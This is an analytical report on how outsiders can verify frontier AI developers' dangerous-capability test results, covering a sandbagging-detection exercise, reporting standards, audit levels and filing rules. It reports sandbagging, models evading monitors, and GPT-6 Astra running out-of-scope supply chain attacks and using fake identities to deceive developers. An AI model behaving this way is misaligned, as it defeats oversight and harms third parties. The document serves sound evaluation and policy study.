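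In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours, or about a week's work for four people. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, when calling every model innocent would have got three right. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models.

The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they found the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct example from a test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after training did not prove sandbagging.

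The higher score may be enough to decide on safeguards. If the invented model rises from 40% to 60% after such training, it has crossed the threshold, whether it had been sandbagging or simply needed an example. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a short-term way to remove possible sandbagging, though it doesn't detect sandbagging reliably. The training worked only when the example came from the test in question, so testers would need a correct solution for each kind of task.

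Sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect in real cases than in the exercise. The first team deliberately built underperformance into its models, as a dishonest developer might, and this kind of sandbagging may be harder to detect than the kind that arises by accident. But a model that sandbags to serve its own goals might resist the training that worked in the exercise. The exercise also used tests with clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. With one team of investigators and so few models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often testers would catch sandbagging in general.

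## What outsiders can verify from a published result

The investigators in the sandbagging exercise could question the models, read their internal activity and retrain them. But most readers of a safety result have only the developer's report. The kinds of gaming outsiders can catch depend on how much of the model and the test they can see.

### From the report to the test room

A reader with only the report can check whether the developer gave enough detail to interpret its scores, whether the numbers are consistent, and whether the threshold matches the one in its safety framework. If a developer reports that its model solved 20 of 50 hacking tasks, a reader can work out the margin of error but can't tell whether the developer ran the test nine other times without reporting the results.

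Anyone who can use the released model can reword the questions in a published safety test to see whether the model learned only the original ones, or repeat the test every month to look for undisclosed changes. Tests of ability are harder to repeat, because the public version refuses many hacking tasks and the developer's filters block others.

Transcripts are full records of what a model read, wrote and did during a test. They can reveal refusals that the developer marked as failures, attempts that ran out of tokens, and tasks that the model solved by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. But a developer can leave out whole runs, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what it is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. When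 OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing.

A tester with privileged access can use versions of the model that the public never sees, such as one that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The tester can also fine-tune the model or study its internal activity. Such access is the best way to find abilities that a weak test missed.

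An observer who watches a test from the loading of the model to the final scoring, as FAA staff witness aircraft tests, can rule out a swapped checkpoint or a late change to the scoring rule. But the developer may have practised the same test 20 times the week before, and the observer would need records of the developer's computer use to find out.

| What the outsider has | Gaming it can expose | Gaming it can miss |
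|---|---|---|
| The report | Missing details; changed thresholds; inconsistent numbers | Hidden runs; false statements |
| The public model | Training to a published test; changes after release | Weak elicitation, if safeguards block the test |
| Transcripts | Refusals counted as inability; cheating; scoring errors | Missing runs; test awareness that the model doesn't write down |
| Privileged access | Weak elicitation; some sandbagging | Earlier results that the developer discarded |
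| Presence during the test | A swapped checkpoint; altered scoring | Practice runs; training on similar tasks |

### What a report has to contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, with 28 criteria in six groups. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to hacking. To meet the extended standard, the invented developer would have to add a good deal to its sentence about a 40% score.

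| Group | Criteria | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attackers it has in mind, the scores that would show the danger is present or absent, and a sample task |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of tasks, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and budget |
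| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same tasks, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Its conclusion, what would have changed it, any disagreements, and the time it had to study the results before release |

A reviewer gives one point for each criterion the report fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so only 22 or 23 of the 28 would normally apply to a single test.

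For full credit on the threat relevance criterion, a developer must state what different ranges of scores would imply about a model's skill, and whether it set those ranges before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample passage about an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has that skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

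The model report itself must contain all the information. This rule matters when a developer alters a published test. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That may have improved the test, but readers can't compare the new scores with older ones unless they know exactly what changed.

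A developer can keep hazardous details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms in the report that it received them. Readers then at least know that someone outside the company has seen the missing information.

STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer that gave its model one attempt per task and no command line could get full credit for describing those conditions clearly. A reviewer who sees only the report also can't tell whether the description is true.

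### How complete recent reports are

The *Evaluation Cards* study found that almost all published results lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported a model's results on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers gave none. Every result for AI agents, which use tools over many steps as a hacking model does, lacked a description of the test plan and its limits.

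Reuel and colleagues also checked 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 items, such as the benchmark's purpose, scoring method and known weaknesses. The median benchmark had 10.7% of these items, and none had a link to a registered plan. The median probably makes developers look worse than they are, because the study took many of the items from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. Most of the benchmarks also measure general ability rather than danger.

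Reports are often vague about outside testing too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such testing as of December 2025 and found that system cards often left out the outside testers' methods and sometimes their names.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is more informative than these averages suggest. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the test can partly show whether Astra's resistance extends beyond its training examples. The card also has a public change log. On September 22, 19 days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Readers would have struggled to find that mistake from the first version alone.

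### When a model fails every attempt

Suppose a tester gives a model 30 attempts to break into a computer system, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)^30. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n failed attempts,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 attempts, the bound is about 9.5%, so a model that breaks in almost one time in ten could still fail every attempt by chance. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, in this case 10%.

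Much lower rates can be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). The 30-attempt test would record no successes about 74% of the time (0.99^30).

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance of a break-in over 100 attempts at that rate |
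|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The bound holds only for the prompts, tools and token budget in the test.

Averages can also hide what an attacker could achieve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten long hacking scenarios, but Astra solved nine of them at least once.

### A trial that found no effect

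A similar problem affects uplift studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

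These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The true completion rate with AI could therefore have been nearly double the rate without it. The trial would have needed about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

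Other results from the trial hint at a small benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

The participants also used models from mid-2025. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that those models did not transform what novices could do, but not as evidence that a 2026 model is safe. Trials with people take months to run and analyse, so developers will often have released a better model by the time the results come out.

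### How much access outside testers get

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate" precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to clarify the term.

At Access Level 1, a tester can query the model and read its answers and written reasoning. The tester also gets saved checkpoints and a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse requests, and can turn the safety filters on and off. The developer gives only brief assurances about its own tests. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

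At Access Level 2, the tester can also fine-tune the model, see the probability it assigns to each possible token, and read a detailed account of the developer's test methods. The probabilities make rare answers easier to study. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, a tester who samples a single answer will usually miss it, but can use the probabilities to measure the 2% directly, at least for short answers.

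Access Level 3 lets a tester read and alter the model's internal activity, and read the training data and full transcripts of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues found no outside tester with this level of access to a closed model.

They suggest the lowest level for minor updates, the middle one for large jumps in ability, and the highest when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think developers could offer the middle level now without serious security risks.

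All three levels allow testers at least the 20 business days that the EU Code recommends. Outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which is less time than even the lowest level allows. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't build new ones or repeat those that fail.

Developers have some good reasons to limit access, since an outsider could leak trade secrets or lose control of a version with no safeguards. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. Deeper access would therefore require stronger security at the testing body as well as the developer.

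### Four levels of audit

A tester usually examines one model, while an auditor can also examine the company's records, staff and decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each higher level would justify more confidence in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
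| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one system and some internal documents | Abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safety measures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months, with some access to model internals, company records and staff | Cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
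| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, plus surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

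At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for facts they can't check. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was one of the first audits at this level, according to Brundage and colleagues.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could expect to catch a company that ran its hacking test ten times and published only the lowest score. The auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and, if the new scores were much higher than the published ones, could look for unpublished runs in its testing logs. The auditor would also check that customers were using the version the company had tested.

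An audit can reach a correct conclusion about one model and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe one such error, portfolio blindness, in which the auditor approves the flagship product but never looks at a riskier model that staff use internally. An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list its assumptions and to expire when one no longer holds.

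In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that test or audit AI, or that could sell related services, so they have an interest in wider demand for audits. But the estimated costs are small for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI development.

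### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI claimed in its system card that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. As part of the evidence, OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

AISI's results for a pre-release version of the same model were less reassuring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in a simulated security test, Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate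 security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope explicitly.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because they come from different situations. OpenAI replayed ordinary programming work, in which serious misbehaviour was very rare. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks. AISI gave the models a security test, turned off the filters that normally block attacks, and drew on earlier incidents to look for a known kind of failure. OpenAI's data were also less uniform than its summary suggests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source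 Maintainers in Testing* points out that Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, although it received fewer flags overall.

AISI's comparison also has a weakness, because some of the difference could reflect skill. A completed attack requires both the tendency to attack and the ability to succeed, and Astra is a much better hacker than the older models. Skill doesn't explain all of the difference, because Astra also engaged in a range of unauthorised activity at a higher rate. AISI said the test's main limitation was that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation. The best reading is that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's programming tasks but worse in AISI's security test, so OpenAI's general claim about staying within scope was too broad. Outsiders could not have learned this from the system card alone.

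#### Outside testers also make mistakes

In December 2026, AISI published a test of hacking ability called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

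For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the same calculation as for repeated failures gives a 95% lower bound on the success rate of 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. AISI disclosed this, so readers can count the interrupted run as a failure and see that the success rate would still be 92%.

AISI also disclosed a mistake in its set-up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router setting let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The result shows that the models could take over the network from a favourable starting point, but not that they could have reached that point from outside. It may still understate their ability in other respects,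 since AISI noted that better software, larger budgets or human help could improve the results.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about the risk from ordinary customers, but it does not undermine the finding about what the model can do if someone gets past those safeguards.

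### Proof that a model produced a score

Cryptography and special hardware could let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular score without handing over the model. One method, hardware attestation, uses a processor with a secret signing key installed by its manufacturer. The processor computes a hash of the model and a hash of the test as it loads them. It then runs the test and signs a record of the hashes and the score. An outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the model's hash with that of the version customers use.

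A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the test, and generates a proof that those weights produced the stated answers to the stated questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, but generating one for a large model takes an enormous amount of extra computation.

Neither method is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues think such privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to use. Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation only in AAL-4. They would also have inspectors take apart sample chips to look for tampering, because a signature can't be trusted if someone has compromised the processor.

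If these problems were solved, a developer could no longer invent a score, secretly change the scoring software or test a different checkpoint from the one it named. But it could still choose which genuine results to publish. A model's answers depend partly on random numbers, so a developer could run the hacking test 20 times and publish proof of only the lowest score.

To prevent this, an outsider could choose the tasks and random numbers after the developer had committed to a model and a hashed test plan. A tamper-evident log of every run would help too, provided it covered all the computers the developer could use. For a hacking test, the proof must cover the simulated network, the tools and the time limit as well as the model, because they all affect the result.

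None of this would make a weak test stronger. A developer could give its model one attempt per task and no way to run code, then obtain a valid proof of the resulting low score. The proof would also be valid if the model had recognised the test and deliberately failed.

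## Designing a filing rule for frontier AI

Even a proven score can be misleading, so a filing rule has to cover the whole testing process, from the first plan to the changes a developer makes after release. Drug and aircraft regulators already collect most of the kinds of records this rule would require, but AI models differ from drugs and aircraft in ways that limit what a regulator can learn from them.

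### What carries over from drugs and aircraft

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A compound that stays the same | A design, and test parts that match its drawings | A model, plus the prompts, tools and filters around it |
| Agreed outcome | A main measure the company names in advance | Government rules, with a pass mark set before each test | A threshold the developer writes and can revise |
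| Speed of change | Slow; a new compound needs new trials | Slow; the maker must show that changes comply | Fast; a developer can alter a model within weeks |
| Who holds the raw data | The company and the FDA | The manufacturer, though the FAA can inspect and test | The developer, though the EU's AI Office gets samples |
| What is public | The registered outcomes and summary results | Very little test evidence | Summaries, with redactions |

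Drug trials are the better guide to selective reporting, because a registry and a list of every test should help with both drug trials and AI tests. But Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, overstates the comparison by citing drug trials as a field where "we don’t rely on companies to evaluate their own risks". Drug companies run their own trials, although the FDA checks the plans and the raw data.

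The drug analogy fails in other places. An AI model may detect that it is being tested, which a pill cannot do. Doctors care about a drug's average effect, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works, so an average over many prompts can hide the danger.

Aircraft certification is the better guide to products that change, because it includes conformity inspections and because the 737 MAX showed the risk of reusing old evidence. But aircraft engineers can calculate the risk of a rare failure from the known failure rates of parts, and there is no accepted way to do this for a language model. A developer relying on testing alone would need to run about 30 million tasks without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model exceeds its limits no more than once in 10 million tasks.

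### A filing for an invented model

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that laws on disclosing training data often require documents that cannot serve the laws' own aims, a problem they call a specification gap. A filing rule avoids this gap if each record lets the authority check for a particular kind of gaming.

Suppose the invented developer is training a model called Heron and has to file a hacking test. In March, before it has a version fit for release, it lodges a test plan with the authority and publishes the plan's hash. The plan sets out the following:

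- An outside evaluator will write 400 hacking tasks and keep them private.
- The model will have a command line, 50 million tokens for each task and no training to refuse.
- The developer will give the score with cheating counted as failure and again with it counted as success.
- Testers will repeat the test after training the model briefly on solved examples, in case it is sandbagging.
- The developer will add safeguards if the 95% interval for any registered score reaches 50%.

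The plan also lists two pilot tests that the developer has already run on its own tasks.

In May, the developer picks a release candidate and files a hash of its weights, along with the system prompt, filters and tools that customers will get. It then tests the candidate and lists every run, including the one that failed.

| Run | Version | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, pilot | Early checkpoint | 5 million | 124 of 400 (31%) |
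| 2, pilot | Early checkpoint | 50 million | 152 of 400 (38%) |
| 3, cut short by a server fault | Release candidate | 50 million | 50 of 120 (42%) |
| 4, registered | Release candidate | 50 million | 176 of 400 (44%) |
| 5, registered | Release candidate, after brief extra training | 50 million | 208 of 400 (52%) |

Run 4 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so its 95% interval is roughly 39% to 49%, just below the threshold. Run 5 is above the threshold, so the plan requires the developer to add safeguards. Without the plan and the list, the developer could have published run 4 alone and called the model safe.

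The authority receives the full file, which contains the transcripts, the prompts, the scoring software and the developer's computing logs. It can use the logs to check that the list of runs is complete. If every task used its full budget, the five listed runs would have used 68 billion tokens. If the logs show 108 billion tokens of testing, the developer would have to explain the other 40 billion, which would be enough for two more full runs. A developer could still hide a run by recording it as something other than testing, so the authority needs logs from all the developer's computers.

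The authority can also rerun some tasks itself. With 40 tasks chosen at random, the standard error is about 8 points, so the check could reveal a 20-point error in the reported score but would usually miss a 5-point error.

The public summary can be short. The developer might give Heron's score on 400 private hacking tasks (44%, or 52% after brief extra training), its own threshold (50%) and the number of runs (five, one of them incomplete), and state that it strengthened its safeguards before release. If the summary also included the plan's date, the model's hash and a list of what the developer withheld, an outsider could compare Heron with other models and notice if the version changed.

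Six weeks after the release, the developer trains Heron for another month on programming. A quick check like the one in the EU Code's exemption would be a poor trigger for a new filing. On 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so a real rise of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. A better trigger is the change itself, such as extra training beyond a set amount of computation, a new tool or the removal of a filter. For the new filing, the developer would repeat the registered test, list any old evidence it still relies on and explain why that evidence still applies.

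### What customers infer from silence

A law might be unnecessary if customers assumed the worst about any developer that kept quiet. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981. In a simple case, every developer has tested its model and knows its safety score, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and nobody can lie. If all developers kept quiet, customers would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that the remaining hidden scores averaged 25, so developers above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

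The argument breaks down if customers cannot tell whether a silent developer ran a test. Let p be the share of developers that have tested, and let t be the score, as a fraction of 1, at which a developer gains nothing either way. Those with lower scores stay silent alongside those that never tested, and t equals the average score of the whole silent group:

t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × (t ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

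If half the developers have tested (p = 0.5), the threshold t is about 0.41, so any developer that scored below that can stay silent and pass as untested. If 90% have tested, t falls to 0.24. A public registry of tests has a similar effect to raising p, because it shows which silent developers are withholding a result.

Customers also have to care about the danger and understand the report. A company that buys a programming model may not mind much if the model helps someone hack a stranger. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand mandated disclosures nor find them useful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model report, which suggests that customers' suspicion does not force a company to publish on time. The main readers of a detailed filing would be regulators, researchers and rival companies.

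### When a duty to report discourages testing

A developer that has to publish whatever it finds may decide not to test for risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled this choice. If what firms know is held fixed, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers value the information. But firms learn more about their products' risks when they are allowed to withhold bad findings, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society overall.

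In an invented example, a hacking test costs $2 million. It has a 70% chance of a reassuring result, which brings the developer $10 million in extra profit, and a 30% chance of an alarming one, which costs the developer $40 million if published. If the developer may hide an alarming result at no cost, the test is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2, or $5 million, on average. If the developer must publish it, the test is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 − 2, an average loss of $7 million, so the developer will not run it.

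An earlier model, in Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), gives more support to a duty to disclose. Shavell also found that people gather more information when they may stay silent, but he concluded that they gather too much from society's point of view, because some information only tells the holder a little earlier what a product is worth, without improving it. He therefore favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers and thought that only buyers might need the freedom to keep silent. A hacking test is more useful than that kind of information because the developer can respond to the result by adding safeguards. The worry that a duty to disclose would reduce testing is therefore stronger for AI than Shavell's conclusion about sellers would suggest.

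The effect of mandatory disclosure can depend on liability. In the 2006 version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell found that firms have no reason to hide a risk under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause even if they were careful. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then give the same result. But a catastrophe could cost more than an AI company can pay, so strict liability would not fully remove its reason to hide the largest risks.

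Compulsory minimum tests solve part of the problem. If the law required every developer above a certain size to run the Heron test, the developer in the example could not avoid the $7 million loss by staying ignorant. SB 53 prescribes no tests, but the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations for new legislation under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

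Minimum tests would not make a developer look for dangers that nobody has listed, and they might encourage it to stop at the minimum. A developer that thought of a new test for manipulation would still have to decide whether to run it, knowing that finding a danger could reduce sales. The rule could make developers more willing to run extra tests by letting them file the results in confidence for a fixed period, and by reducing penalties for dangers they find and report themselves. Outside testers would also have to look for new dangers, since they do not lose sales when they find one.

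### Who chooses and pays the tester

Outside testers also have reasons to go easy on AI companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they will be hired again (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new laws on AI auditors, has raised the same conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Even a tester that charges no fee can depend on the company. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

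An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy for this conflict in another industry. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true emissions were typically higher.

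The researchers ran a two-year randomised trial on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The charity 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, says that 233 of the plants came under a new system. The rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
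- Independent technicians went back to measure a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and that far fewer plants received a false report of compliance. Plants audited under this system then reduced their pollution, which suggests that a filing rule that produces honest reports can change what companies do as well as what regulators know. But the researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment does not show whether random assignment would work without the re-checks.

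The re-checks are the easiest part to copy for AI, provided the developer keeps the exact version it tested. If a developer misreported three of 20 tests, an authority that reran four at random would have about a 51% chance of picking at least one of the three. Random assignment is harder to copy because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and an assigned tester without the right skills might give an honest but misleadingly low score. Gujarat's auditors also had a fixed legal limit to measure against, while AI developers write their own thresholds.

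California has begun to regulate testers without eliminating their conflicts of interest. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, create a register of AI auditors and an optional state credential. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not have financial or other interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditing firm also cannot assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work within the previous year. Neither law requires developers to get an audit.

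The November recommendations are closer to the Gujarat system. They would license auditors and have the state consider assigning them, CalMatters reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund auditors, because safety claims now rely "entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors they select. That description is fair for most private testing, but it omits the tests run by AISI, a government body.

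### Fines and gains

In May 2026, Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 11 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be about $1.4 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

A company deciding whether to break the rule would compare the expected fine with what it could gain. If releasing a model a month early raised that month's revenue by 5%, a company with $47 billion in annual revenue would take in about $196 million more, although its gain in profit would be smaller. Offsetting that revenue would take 196 maximum fines under SB 53. Even the FRONTIER Act's proposed fine of $1 million a day would total only $30 million over the month. The maximum EU fine would be enough to offset it if the company thought it had more than about a 14% chance of paying that fine.

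The likelihood of being fined matters as much as the size of the fine, as the FDA's record on missing trial results shows. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness because its enforcement depends on the attorney general. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue a company for failing to comply.

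Losing access to a market is a stronger threat than a fine. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. If the company earned a fifth of its $47 billion revenue in the EU, being shut out would cost it about $26 million a day, and the total loss would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. The FDA already has this kind of power over new drugs. A regulator may hesitate to use this power over a late report, though, because customers who rely on the model would also suffer.

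A court can also take away a company's gains. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and wants a judge to make it give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Unlike a fixed fine, such an order grows with the company's revenue. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

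### Objections to mandatory disclosure

A transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it, which is a good reason to withhold it from the public but not from an authority. California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports and employees' reports from public records requests. An authority that collected every transcript would become a target for hackers. It could instead inspect the transcripts on the developer's premises and keep only their hashes, so that it could detect any later edits.

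**Trade secrets.** Companies have a stronger case for hiding some parts of a filing than others. A rival learns little about how to build Heron from its score or the number of runs, but it could learn much more from the software that lets the model take many steps. The public version can omit that software if the authority sees everything. Under the November recommendations, licensed verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Secrecy could also expire. A testing method that is valuable today may have little commercial value in two years, but researchers could still use it to check old claims.

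**Compelled speech.** The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, the government has more freedom to require companies to disclose undisputed facts about a product. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court saw this as forcing companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

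A filing rule is harder to challenge in court if it requires measurements and lets the company explain what it thinks they mean. A score, a version number and a list of runs look much more like facts about a product than an estimate of catastrophic risk does. A duty to state how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe would be easier to challenge, since experts disagree about how to estimate it. Courts have not yet settled whether safety test results count as facts of this kind.

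A long wait before every release would be a serious burden. DeepSeek updated "deepseek-chat" about every 58 days, so a 30-day wait before each release would take up about half the time between versions. Some of those updates might have been fixes that made the model safer. The rule could keep the waiting period for large changes and let developers release urgent fixes first and file afterwards. Much of the paperwork need not delay a release, because a developer can file its plan while the model is still in training.

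At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, Heron's five runs would cost at most $340,000, plus staff time and the evaluator's fee. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford that. A start-up might not, particularly if it also had to pay for a full audit. A public fund could pay for its tests, or the law could require fewer tests from small companies. Exempting them completely would be riskier, since a small company can build a dangerous model too.

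The objection that a filing rule would fix standards too early is the hardest to answer, because the science of testing is immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that test results apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel of Stanford calls the testing of complex AI systems "a mess". If a legislature had written a particular test into law in 2024, companies might still be training models to pass it.

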